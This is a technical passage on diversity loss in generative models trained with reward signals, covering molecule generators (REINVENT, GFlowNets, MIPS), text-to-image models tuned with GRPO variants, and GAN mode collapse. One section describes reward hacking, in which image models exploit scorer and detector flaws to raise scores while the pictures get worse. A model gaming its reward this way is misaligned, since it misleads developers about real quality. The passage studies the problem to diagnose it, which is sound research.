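REINVENT is an open-source molecule generator developed at the drug company AstraZeneca. It uses two copies of a neural network. The *prior* has learned to write plausible molecules from a large database and stays fixed, like the reference model in the previous section. The *agent* starts as a copy of the prior, and reinforcement learning changes it. In *Reinvent 4* (2024), Loeffler, He and colleagues describe how the software sets a target for each molecule T that the agent generates:

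ln P_target(T) = ln P_prior(T) + σ S(T).

Here S(T) is the score, between 0 and 1, and σ is its weight. The loss is the squared difference between this target and the agent's log-probability for the molecule.

This is KL-regularised reinforcement learning in another form. Averaged over the agent's samples, the update that lowers the loss points in the same direction as the update that raises the objective J(π) with β = 1/σ. At the standard setting of σ = 128, β is about 0.008. If two molecules are equally likely under the prior and their scores differ by 0.1, the best policy makes the higher-scoring molecule about 360,000 times as likely as the lower-scoring one.

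Blaschke and colleagues found that once REINVENT reached a region of high-scoring compounds, it kept sampling there. It would generate compounds that shared a scaffold and differed only in the position of a single side group. In the DRD2 experiment, the agent generated 20,000 strings between steps 100 and 300. These yielded only about 500 compounds that were both predicted to be active and similar to compounds known to be active against DRD2.

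Their remedy was a memory that changes the reward during training. In the version that compares scaffolds, it works as follows:

1. The agent generates a batch of molecules, and the predictor scores them.
2. The memory extracts the scaffold of each molecule with a score of at least 0.6.
3. If the scaffold is new, the memory opens a "bucket" for it. Otherwise, the molecule goes into the existing bucket.
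4. Once a bucket holds 25 molecules, any further high-scoring molecule with that scaffold receives a score of 0.

Other versions used fingerprint similarity, identical carbon skeletons or similar carbon skeletons to assign molecules to buckets.

When a molecule scores 0, its target probability falls back to the prior's. If the agent has learned to generate that molecule often, this target is far below the agent's current probability, so the update makes the molecule less likely, even when every molecule in the batch scores 0. GRPO would make no update in that case.

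Loeffler and colleagues rewarded an agent for generating very heavy molecules, then switched the reward to light ones after 500 steps. Within 50 steps of the switch, the agent was generating small molecules again.

Blaschke and colleagues tested the memory on DRD2 and on HTR1A, a serotonin receptor. Each run generated 30,000 molecules. The table counts the distinct molecules with a predicted activity of at least 0.7, together with their scaffolds and carbon skeletons.

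| Target | Memory | Active compounds | Scaffolds | Carbon skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | None | 5,143 | 2,635 | 1,949 |
| DRD2 | Identical scaffolds | 22,312 | 14,850 | 8,220 |
| DRD2 | Similar skeletons | 22,784 | 20,712 | 16,434 |
| HTR1A | None | 9,323 | 7,312 | 5,446 |
| HTR1A | Identical scaffolds | 17,390 | 13,863 | 9,941 |
| HTR1A | Similar skeletons | 17,383 | 15,296 | 12,082 |

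The increase in scaffolds is partly due to the memory's design, since it stops rewarding a scaffold after 25 molecules. A better test is whether the extra compounds resemble ones already known to be active. The DRD2 run produced 759 compounds similar to known active ones outside the predictor's training set when it had no memory, and between 3,401 and 6,130 when it had one, depending on the version. Blaschke and colleagues did not make any of the compounds, so their true activity is unknown.

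Raising the temperature to make sampling more random was a poor substitute for the memory. Of the temperatures the researchers tried without the memory, only 1.25 gave a clear improvement, reaching about half of what the memory achieved. At temperatures of 4 and above, the agent stopped generating valid molecules.

All these counts cover molecules collected over a whole training run. The memory makes the agent move from one region to another, so the final list can be varied even if the agent mostly proposes a few scaffolds at any moment. This suits a chemist who keeps every good compound from the run but is less useful to someone who wants to sample from the finished model.

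Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*, raise a similar objection. They argue that rewarding a molecule for being unlike past samples only indirectly makes the current set varied, and may penalise a useful region just because the model has already sampled from it. Their method draws several sets of molecules for the same request and scores the variety of each set. It then gives more credit to the molecules whose removal would reduce that variety most.

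The paper tested the method on designing molecules to fit a protein's binding pocket, with quality and variety both scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO got no closer than 0.75 to a perfect score on both, which was worse than the pretrained generator's distance of 0.46 before any reinforcement learning. The new method got within 0.38. The paper reported no result for a memory-based method on this task, so the test does not show whether the new method is better than a memory-based one.

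### GFlowNets: making probability proportional to reward

Bengio, Jain and colleagues designed the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward (*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, 2021). Two molecules with the same reward should then be equally likely, whereas the KL-regularised objective would preserve their ratio under the reference model.

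The method treats the building of a molecule as water flowing through pipes. The starting point is the source, each partly built molecule is a junction, and each finished molecule is a drain. The rules are:

1. The flow into a finished molecule equals its reward.
2. At every junction, the flow in equals the flow out.
3. The model chooses each next step with a probability proportional to the flow along it.

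Suppose there are only two finished molecules, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 3. The first step leads either to u, from which the model can only finish A, or to v, from which it can only finish B. The flow must be 1 through u and 3 through v, so the total flow from the source is 4. The model therefore chooses u with probability 1/4 and v with probability 3/4, which are also the probabilities of A and B. A policy that maximised the average reward would always produce B.

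Real molecules are harder to handle because the same one can usually be built in several orders. Suppose the model can also finish A from v. A method that treated each route as a separate outcome would count A's reward twice and give A a probability of 2/5. Bengio and colleagues point out that this error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the model would generate large molecules far more often than small ones simply because there are more ways to build them.

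The flow rules avoid the problem because the flows along both routes to A must add up to 1. One solution sends 0.5 through u and 0.5 through v:

| Step | Flow | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Start to u | 0.5 | 1/8 |
| Start to v | 3.5 | 7/8 |
| u to A | 0.5 | 1 |
| v to A | 0.5 | 1/7 |
| v to B | 3 | 6/7 |

The probability of A is 1/8 + (7/8 × 1/7) = 1/4, as before. Other ways of splitting A's flow give the same result.

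With up to 10^16 partly or fully built molecules, nobody can solve for the flows directly. A neural network estimates them, and training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the flow into and out of each visited state. The training examples don't have to come from the current policy. In the molecule experiment, the model took a random step 5% of the time to keep visiting unfamiliar molecules.

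Sampling molecules in proportion to their reward can produce too many mediocre ones. Bengio and colleagues reduced this problem by raising the reward to the tenth power, so a molecule with twice the original reward of another became 1,024 times as likely to be generated.

### The 2021 comparison

Bengio and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to assemble molecules from 72 building blocks. The reward came from a network that predicted binding to soluble epoxide hydrolase (sEH), a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease. They compared the GFlowNet with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with MARS, which searches by making repeated random edits to molecules. Each method could try up to a million molecules.

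A molecule with a reward above 7 counted as a new mode if its Tanimoto similarity to the representative of every earlier mode was below 0.7. The GFlowNet found over 500 modes, and MARS found fewer than 100. Among molecules with a reward above 8, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds, and MARS again found fewer than 100.

MARS, like the GFlowNet, is designed to sample molecules in proportion to reward and would eventually do so, so comparing the two mainly tests speed. PPO is the better test of whether maximising reward reduces variety. The GFlowNet's 1,000 best molecules were the most varied, with an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO. They also had the highest average reward, 8.17 compared with 7.82 for PPO.

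### How a GFlowNet can miss modes

A GFlowNet can still miss good molecules. The proof that it samples in proportion to reward assumes that training reaches every possible route and the network matches all the flows exactly. If training never visits a region, nothing corrects the flow into it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training must explore enough.

In the GFlowNet paper's molecule task, the predicted flow rose less steeply than the reward, so the best molecules received less probability than they should have. The paper suggests that the model saw too few of them because they are rare. A separate grid task had 16 high-reward regions, but the initial data came from only 4, and the reward was a predictor trained on the data so far. Within five rounds, the GFlowNet had found only 10 of the 16 regions, though it was faster than the other methods.

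### When every molecule in the batch is different

Inverse probability scaling, from the previous section, has the same aim as a GFlowNet. It divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in a group of samples, which works when there are only a few possible outcomes. But a molecule generator may produce a hundred different molecules in a group of a hundred, so each one's estimated probability is 1/100. Every reward is then multiplied by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation cancels out.

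A larger group helps only a little. If a molecule with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in a group of 100, it has about a 1% chance of appearing there again. Its estimated probability is therefore usually 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too high.

Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, replace the count with a calculation. The name stands for *marginal inverse probability scaling*. The policy already knows the probability of each step it took, so it can multiply these to get the probability of the whole route. A second network looks at the finished molecule and estimates how likely the policy was to have taken that particular route to it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total probability of the molecule:

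P(molecule) = P(route) / P(route | molecule).

Suppose four routes lead to a molecule, each with probability 0.001, so its total probability is 0.004. If the model samples one of these routes, the second network should give that route a probability of 1/4 conditional on the molecule. Dividing 0.001 by 1/4 gives 0.004, so a single sample is enough to recover the total if the second network is accurate. That network trains alongside the policy, on the routes the policy takes.

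Sandhu and colleagues first tested this on grids small enough to compute every probability exactly. They measured the distance between the final policy and a reward-proportional distribution on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

| Possible outcomes | Group size | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 0.398 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.558 | 0.436 | 0.002 |
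| 4,096 | 64 | 0.573 | 0.537 | 0.005 |

With 16 outcomes, counting works as well as the second network. With 4,096 outcomes and groups of 64, counting is barely better than GRPO. On a grid with 1,024 outcomes, removing the second network and using only the probability of the sampled route raised the distance from 0.003 to 0.574.

### From one molecule to 45,794

The molecule experiment used the sEH target again, but the model built molecules through simulated chemical reactions, choosing from 17 reaction types and 350 inexpensive building blocks. Sandhu and colleagues trained GRPO, GRPO with inverse probability scaling, MIPS-GRPO, and RGFN, a GFlowNet made for this task. They ran each method with three random seeds for 4,000 steps and then drew 50,000 molecules from each final policy.

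A molecule counted as a new high-reward mode if it scored above 7 and had a Tanimoto similarity of at most 0.5 to every mode already counted. The count started with the highest-scoring molecule. The table gives averages over the three runs.

| Method | Unique molecules | High-reward modes | Scaffolds above a score of 7 | Mean score of all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.54 |
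| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 17 | 0 | 0 | 4.68 |
| RGFN | 34,744 | 18 | 25 | 4.19 |
| MIPS-GRPO | 45,794 | 70 | 149 | 4.47 |

In each of its three runs, GRPO produced a single molecule 50,000 times, yet it had the highest mean score. A developer who watched only that score would have chosen it. It has a zero in the column for high-reward modes because its three molecules scored 6.60, 6.88 and 6.15, below the threshold of 7.

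GRPO also failed to maximise the reward. The reward was e^(8 × score), so it was about 40 times as large for a molecule scoring 7 as for one scoring 6.54, and the MIPS and RGFN runs show that such molecules were available. GRPO converged on a good molecule before it found a better one, and it could not continue the search once its proposals had no variety.

The problem with counting repeats may explain the 17 molecules from inverse probability scaling. Few molecules would have repeated within a group of 100 early in training, so the method probably behaved much like ordinary GRPO. By the time repeats were common enough to count, the model would already have stopped proposing most of the alternatives.

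The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, replay of earlier molecules or added exploration, and the study did not include a memory like REINVENT's, under which the single molecule would have earned no reward after 25 copies. The result is strong evidence that plain GRPO can collapse completely on this task and that MIPS can prevent it, but it does not show that MIPS is better than the memory drug designers already use. MIPS also needs a building process with definite steps and no loops.

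### Why counting unique molecules misleads

A count of unique molecules gives a poor compound the same weight as a promising one. RGFN produced about three-quarters as many unique molecules as MIPS-GRPO but only about a quarter as many high-reward modes. Most of the unique molecules from both were mediocre. On average, only about 163 of MIPS-GRPO's 45,794 and about 27 of RGFN's 34,744 scored above 7.

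Counting distinct outputs also gives a trivial variant the same weight as a new idea. In a second experiment by Sandhu and colleagues, the model proposed evolutionary trees for ten species, choosing the branching pattern and the length of each branch. In a million samples, GRPO with inverse probability scaling produced an average of 263,532 distinct trees. But the trees in each of the three runs had only 11 to 13 branching patterns, and otherwise differed only in branch lengths. MIPS-GRPO produced about 956,000 branching patterns.

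A measure called *#Circles* handles near-copies better. Gummesson Svensson and colleagues define it for a set H of molecules that score above a threshold:

#Circles = the largest number of molecules in H such that every two are at least a distance D apart.

One measure of diversity is the largest number of molecules that can be chosen from a set so that every pair is at least a distance D apart. A thousand variants of one compound, all closer together than D, count as one.

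The mode counts in the sEH experiments are similar to #Circles but take molecules one at a time, in order of score, which can give a lower number. Suppose B is close to both A and C, but A and C are far apart. If B has the highest score, it is counted first and excludes the other two, giving one mode. #Circles would choose A and C, giving two. The count also depends on the similarity cutoff, so the 500 modes from 2021 (cutoff 0.7) are not comparable with the 70 from MIPS-GRPO (cutoff 0.5).

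GX-Chen and colleagues modified REINVENT's reward using MARA, their method for making good outputs equally likely, and reported #Circles for the results. Their SYNTH task combined predicted binding to a protein with drug-likeness, a limit on certain chemical groups and a check that software could find a synthesis route for the molecule. The ALL-AMIDE task also required every reaction in that route to be of one common type. Each run scored up to 10,000 molecules, and the table gives averages over five runs.

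| Task and reward threshold | Unique molecules, REINVENT | Unique molecules, MARA | #Circles, REINVENT | #Circles, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

On SYNTH at the 0.85 threshold, REINVENT's 1,614 unique molecules covered only about 7 distinct regions. A chemist who saw only the molecule count would overestimate the variety. The task may explain some of this concentration, since very few regions may contain molecules that score above 0.85. #Circles counts only the regions a run found, so it can't be used to tell how many the run missed.

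MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules in all four comparisons, but it did not improve coverage. On SYNTH at the 0.80 threshold, it found more unique molecules but scored lower on #Circles, a measure of coverage, and both differences were statistically significant. This fits how MARA works, since it gives a region with a thousand good variants a thousand times the probability of a region with one.

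## Text-to-image models tuned to please a scoring model

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt and a *seed*, a number that fixes the random noise the model starts from. With the same prompt and a new seed, the picture should change. Developers often train these models further to score well with a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. After this training, different seeds may give nearly the same face, pose and background. The pixels still differ, so counting unique images would miss the repetition.

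### Removing noise in steps

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe how the flow version works. Training mixes a real image x₀ with pure noise x₁ to give

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

which is mostly image when t is near 0 and mostly noise when t is near 1. The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Diffusion models differ in the details but also start with noise and remove it gradually.

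Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision. The policy takes the prompt and the current noisy image as input and outputs a slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only after the last step, when the finished image can be scored. Black, Janner and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, DDPO, in 2023.

Flow-GRPO and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brought GRPO to image generation. An ordinary flow model has no randomness after the starting noise, so its steps have no convenient probabilities for training to raise or lower. Both methods therefore add noise at every step during training. In a typical Flow-GRPO run, the model generates 24 pictures for one prompt, using 10 steps for each, and the update makes the steps that led to pictures with above-average scores more likely. After training, the model goes back to using 40 steps without the added noise.

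### What the scorers reward

PickScore, a common scorer, learned from the choices of website visitors who wrote a prompt, saw two generated pictures and picked the one they preferred (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Dirac Delta*). A similar scorer, HPSv2, learned from about 434,000 images arranged in pairs. Each scorer gives a picture a single number that reflects both its appeal and its match to the prompt. Other rewards are more like the checkers used for puzzles. GenEval, for example, uses an object detector to test whether a picture of "a carrot and a couch" contains both.

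These scorers rate each picture on its own, so the twentieth copy of a pleasing portrait scores as well as the first. A learned scorer also rarely gives two different pictures exactly the same score, whereas both answers in the 1-or-2 task earned exactly 1. A portrait facing the camera might score 0.242 and a profile 0.240. With a weak KL penalty, even small gaps in score lead to large differences in probability under the best policy.

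GRPO can enlarge these gaps further, because its standard formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Three pictures with scores of 0.240, 0.241 and 0.242 receive advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as they would with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which the shares of different looks change as they would under the natural gradient. In this model, if one look scores even slightly higher than the rest, it eventually replaces them all. A real network won't follow this model exactly.

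### The same picture from different seeds

When Liu, Huang and colleagues gave a Flow-GRPO model the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the faces had almost identical expressions and viewpoints. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined a public Flow-GRPO model trained on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty. Its pictures all had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly the same composition.

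Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, measured the loss of diversity in FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with downloadable weights. They trained it to maximise PickScore and generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. The last column of the table gives the *Vendi score*, the effective number of different pictures after accounting for partial similarity between them. It extends the exponential of entropy, which is one of the Hill numbers.

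| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | Separate aesthetic score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.226 | 5.84 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 6.31 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 6.00 | 3.64 |

Reward training cut the Vendi score almost in half. The penalty preserved some of the variety, but the pictures also scored lower.

The usual entropy bonus is of little use here. At each step, the policy is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the network's prediction. The network controls the centre, but a fixed schedule sets the width. With d numbers in the image representation and noise variance s² at that step, the entropy is

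H = (d/2) [1 + ln(2πs²)],

which contains nothing that training can change. Tan and colleagues confirmed that this entropy stayed constant while the pictures became more alike. A bonus for it left the Vendi score at 2.74, slightly below plain Flow-GRPO.

A model can collapse even when the entropy at each step stays constant, because the network also determines how noise turns into an image. Training can change this process so that many seeds produce the same picture, even though the starting noise is as varied as before. Tan and colleagues therefore rewarded spread among the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the generated images. One version reached a Vendi score of 6.41, above the untrained model's, with a PickScore of 0.235.

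### Measuring distance between pictures

The basic test is to fix the prompt, vary the seed and measure how much the pictures differ. A *perceptual distance* compares features computed by a neural network. It works better than comparing pixels, because moving a face slightly to the left changes thousands of them. LPIPS, an older measure, weights the features to fit human judgements and compares them at matching positions in the two pictures, so it is sensitive to texture and layout. DreamSim summarises each whole picture using three networks, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, and is fine-tuned on people's judgements of similarity.

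Liu, Li and colleagues generated 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts, using the same 40 seeds for every model. They measured each model's diversity by averaging the squared DreamSim distance over the 780 pairs of pictures for each prompt, and then over the prompts. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), training each separately on PickScore and HPSv2. Their plot of DreamSim embeddings shows the area covered by the pictures shrinking steadily during GRPO training. The table gives their results for PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The penalty strength was β = 0.001.

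| Base model | Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | None | 0.265 | 0.748 |
| SD1.5 | GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 |
| SD1.5 | GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| SD3.5-M | None | 0.173 | 0.647 |
| SD3.5-M | GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 |
| SD3.5-M | GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 |

### Comparing models at the same reward

On SD1.5, diversity is 0.415 with the KL penalty and 0.380 without it, but the penalised model also has a lower reward. Diversity usually falls as reward rises, so if every method trains for the same number of steps, any method that slows training will look better for diversity.

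If diversity fell in a straight line as GRPO raised the reward from 0.265 to 0.593, plain GRPO would have had a diversity of about 0.43 at a reward of 0.550, slightly higher than the penalised model's 0.415. The real curve may not be straight, but these two endpoints give no evidence that the penalty did better than stopping early. On SD3.5-M, the penalised model is ahead on both measures, so the penalty did help a little there.

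The remedy is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot diversity against reward for each method. At a given reward, the method with the higher curve has kept more diversity. The plot also shows the reward each method reaches at a given level of diversity. The prompts, seeds, number of steps and other sampling settings must stay the same, because they can also affect diversity.

### Why the penalty weakens

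As in the 1-or-2 task, the KL penalty acts only on pictures the model still samples, so it does little to bring back a kind of picture that has become rare. Liu, Li and colleagues give this as one reason image models lose variety despite the penalty.

Liu, Huang and colleagues identify a second weakness, in how the penalty is spread over the denoising steps. They generated pictures that shared their first few steps and then separated. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity, since these steps settle the overall structure. Yet the penalty at each step is

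(distance between the two models' predictions)² / (2σ_t² Δt),

where σ_t² is the noise variance and Δt is the size of the step. Flow-GRPO sets σ_t² in proportion to t/(1 − t), which is 9 at t = 0.9 and 1/9 at t = 0.1. The same change in the prediction therefore costs 81 times less near the start, when the composition takes shape, than near the end, when only details remain.

The *Flow-GRPO* paper reports more favourable results for the penalty. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same high reward as without one, and kept better image quality and diversity. This agrees with the other evidence that some penalty is better than none, but some variety was still lost. Zhang and Liu tested the public GenEval model that Flow-GRPO had trained with a penalty of β = 0.04, and found that the average distance between pictures for the same prompt had fallen from 0.36 before training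 to 0.24. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it made little difference to performance in their experiments.

### DRIFT: paying for distance

Liu, Li and colleagues call their remedy DRIFT. It changes GRPO in three ways:

1. The model generates twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt, and training uses only the half that forms the tightest cluster in DreamSim space.
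2. Training adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, with more noise in the early denoising steps.
3. Each picture earns a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the others in its group, up to a limit.

The first change helps preserve variety by removing pictures with unusually high or low scores, which would otherwise pull the policy sharply towards one look. In a separate test on SD1.5, training on a tight cluster of 8 pictures chosen from 16 gave a higher reward and a diversity of 0.58, compared with 0.47 when training used all 16.

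The distance bonus changes which policy is best, although the paper includes a theorem that it does not. The theorem would require the bonus to add up to the same amount for every picture, but by the paper's own formula it adds up to the finished picture's distance from the others, which varies. The bonus probably has to change the best policy if it is to prevent collapse.

Liu, Li and colleagues report that DRIFT gives 3.88% to 81.42% more diversity at matched reward. Each figure is DRIFT's average gain over several competing training methods, and the results cover two base models, two scorers and four measures of diversity. The largest gain was on SD3.5-M with PickScore, in recall, which measures how much of the untrained model's range the new pictures cover. DRIFT scored 0.17, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the other methods and 1 for the untrained model, so it still left most of that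 range uncovered. The smallest gain was in the Vendi score on SD1.5 with HPSv2, where DiverseGRPO beat DRIFT.

DRIFT's average gains in DreamSim distance, which it also used in training, were 11% to 36%. With PickScore on SD1.5, GRPO lowered diversity from 0.748 to 0.380. DRIFT's diversity was 0.570, so it avoided about half of that loss.

### DiverseGRPO: paying for rare groups

DiverseGRPO gives a picture a bonus for belonging to a small group rather than for its distance from other pictures. It computes the DreamSim distances among the pictures for a prompt, then sorts them into visual modes with *spectral clustering*, which groups items by how strongly they are connected. A picture in a group of n_k, out of N pictures, earns a bonus of √(N/n_k) times a fixed weight. If nine of twelve portraits face the camera and three are profiles, the bonuses before weighting are 1.15 and 2. This resembles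 inverse probability scaling, but it adds to the reward instead of dividing it. Clustering also lets the method count how common each kind of picture is, even though every picture is technically unique.

The method also applies the penalty only in the first four steps, when the composition takes shape. In those steps, it removes the variance from the denominator, which makes the penalty stronger.

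| Base model and scorer | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 |

These DreamSim figures are gains of 14% to 19%, with equal or slightly higher image quality scores. They are on a different scale from the DRIFT experiments. Flow-GRPO ran without a KL penalty here because the penalty slowed its improvement too much for a comparison at equal quality. The table therefore does not show whether the new penalty is better than the ordinary one. When Liu, Li and colleagues tested DiverseGRPO themselves with PickScore, its DreamSim diversity was 17% to 18% above GRPO's and its reward was higher, which supports the original result.

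### Rewarding a set for covering named categories

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for cases where the developer knows which kinds of variety matter. The method rewards a set of pictures for including a good example of each category on a list. It takes the set's best score for each category and adds these scores together.

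Suppose the categories are red and green, and three pictures have these scores:

| Picture | Red | Green | Loss to the set if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The set scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. In the simplest version of the method, each picture's credit is the amount the set's score would drop without it. Picture C receives the most credit, even though its own scores add up to less than those of A or B.

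This changes which policy is best. If a policy gives category d a probability q_d, a set of k pictures contains on average

Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

categories. With two categories and k = 1, the result is always 1, which is why the reward in the 1-or-2 task could not favour an even split. With k = 2, a 90-to-10 split gives 1.18 and an even split gives 1.5. For any k above 1, equal shares are the only optimum, leaving aside the KL penalty.

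Onoda and colleagues applied the method to pictures of people, using automatic labels for five categories of perceived race. They generated 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations that were not in the training prompts. Their *fairness score*, calculated over all the pictures together, is 1 when the five categories are equally common and 0 when every picture falls in one category. The scores in the table are based on labels from FairFace, a classifier not used in training.

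| Method | SD3.5-M | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.494 | 0.387 |
| GRPO, scoring pictures separately | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Multi-axis max@K | 0.771 | 0.581 |

Measures of image quality and of match to the prompt stayed about the same. But a score pooled across occupations can improve when different occupations favour different categories, even if each occupation still favours one. After training, the 16 pictures SD3.5-M made for a single occupation included all five categories 19% of the time, up from 9%. With equal shares, the figure would be 86%, so most of the imbalance for individual prompts remained.

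The categories are crude, and no human raters checked the results. The method also does not improve variety outside the listed categories, and it cannot produce images in a category that the model never draws.

### Collapse or a flaw in the scorer?

A model may also earn a high score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this *reward hacking* and describes it as using shortcuts that raise the score while making the pictures worse. The *Flow-GRPO* paper uses the same term for a loss of diversity, but the two problems need different remedies. A perfect scorer that rates one picture at a time would stop the exploitation, but the model could still collapse onto one excellent picture.

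Other measures can help tell them apart. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1, another preference scorer, and raised its score from 0.304 to 0.372. But a separate measure of how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.405 to 0.376, and GenEval accuracy fell from 66% to 56%. They also note that models trained on this scorer alone tend to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures. This pattern is a sign of exploitation. When the reward also included the prompt-matching measure, prompt matching and GenEval accuracy both ended above their starting values.

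In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, by contrast, all five quality measures not used in the reward rose while the Vendi score fell, which suggests that the model collapsed onto pictures that other scorers also rate highly. But scorers trained on similar human preferences can share faults, so people should also judge a sample of the pictures.

Failed pictures can be wrong in many different ways, so a model may lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes. The next step is therefore to discard the bad pictures and measure diversity again. Zhang and Liu did this for 127 prompts on which the GenEval model had at least three correct pictures out of eight both before and after training. Among the correct pictures, the average distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so fewer mistakes explain little of the loss. The same detector was used for the reward and to decide which pictures were correct,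 so an independent judge would make the evidence stronger.

The two problems can occur in the same model. Before reward training, SD3.5-M drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. The version trained without a KL penalty drew an animal instead and passed on all 32 seeds, so part of its higher score came from learning how the detector labels things. On "a cow and a horse", the same version's images converged on one composition that usually failed. It passed on 3 of 32 seeds, compared with 9 before training and 30 for the version trained with a penalty.

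## Generative adversarial networks that drop parts of their training data

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators before diffusion models replaced them. A GAN trains a generator alongside a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones and whose feedback trains the generator. The generator should reproduce the full range of its training data, but it often leaves out large parts.

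Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The *generator* G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The *discriminator* D takes an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. Both networks train on the same objective:

V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first term averages over real images and the second over generated ones. Training alternates between discriminator updates that raise V and generator updates that lower it.

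For a given generator, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)),

where p_data and p_G are the probabilities of x in the data and under the generator. Substituting this into the objective gives V = −ln 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_G). The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. The best generator therefore reproduces every mode of the data in the right proportion. Nothing in this ideal objective favours collapse, so the cause must lie in how real networks train.

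### Why the generator jumps between modes

The result above assumes that the discriminator fully adapts to every change in the generator. In practice, the discriminator stays fixed during each generator update, so only the second term of V depends on the generator. That term is an average over the generator's outputs, and it is lowest when every output is the single image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each ordinary generator update is therefore a partial collapse towards one point, as *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out.

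Suppose the data contain two images, A and B, in equal numbers, and the generator produces A 90% of the time. The best discriminator rates A at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 and B at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If each network in turn moves all the way to its best response, the result is an endless cycle:

| Generator's output | Rating of A after the discriminator responds | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.36 | 0.83 |
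| All B | 1 | 0.33 |
| All A | 0.33 | 1 |
| All B | 1 | 0.33 |

Small steps would avoid this. If the generator moved a little probability from A to B and the discriminator then adapted fully, its ratings of A and B would approach 0.5 and the generator would settle at an even split. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges under conditions like these. They warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator can lead to "the Helvetica scenario", in which many values of the generator's random input z produce the same image.

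A real generator also cannot jump straight to a missing mode, because its updates depend on how the discriminator's rating would change if an existing output changed slightly. If every small change to the current outputs lowers their ratings, these updates will not lead the generator to a missing image, even if the discriminator would rate that image close to 1.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the cycling with a simple dataset of points in eight small clusters around a ring. Each cluster followed a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The standard GAN put almost all its probability on one cluster at a time and moved from cluster to cluster as training continued, without ever settling. A second experiment, with handwritten digits, produced similar cycling through digit-like blobs.

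Their remedy, *unrolling*, simulates several future discriminator updates so that the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's likely response. In the two-image example, switching from the 90-to-10 split to all B would lower V from −1.18 to −2.40 if the discriminator's ratings stayed fixed. Once the discriminator responds, V rises to −0.95, which is higher than before the switch and therefore worse for the generator. With ten simulated updates, the generator spread over all eight clusters and stayed there. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to the number of updates simulated.

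### Tests with known modes

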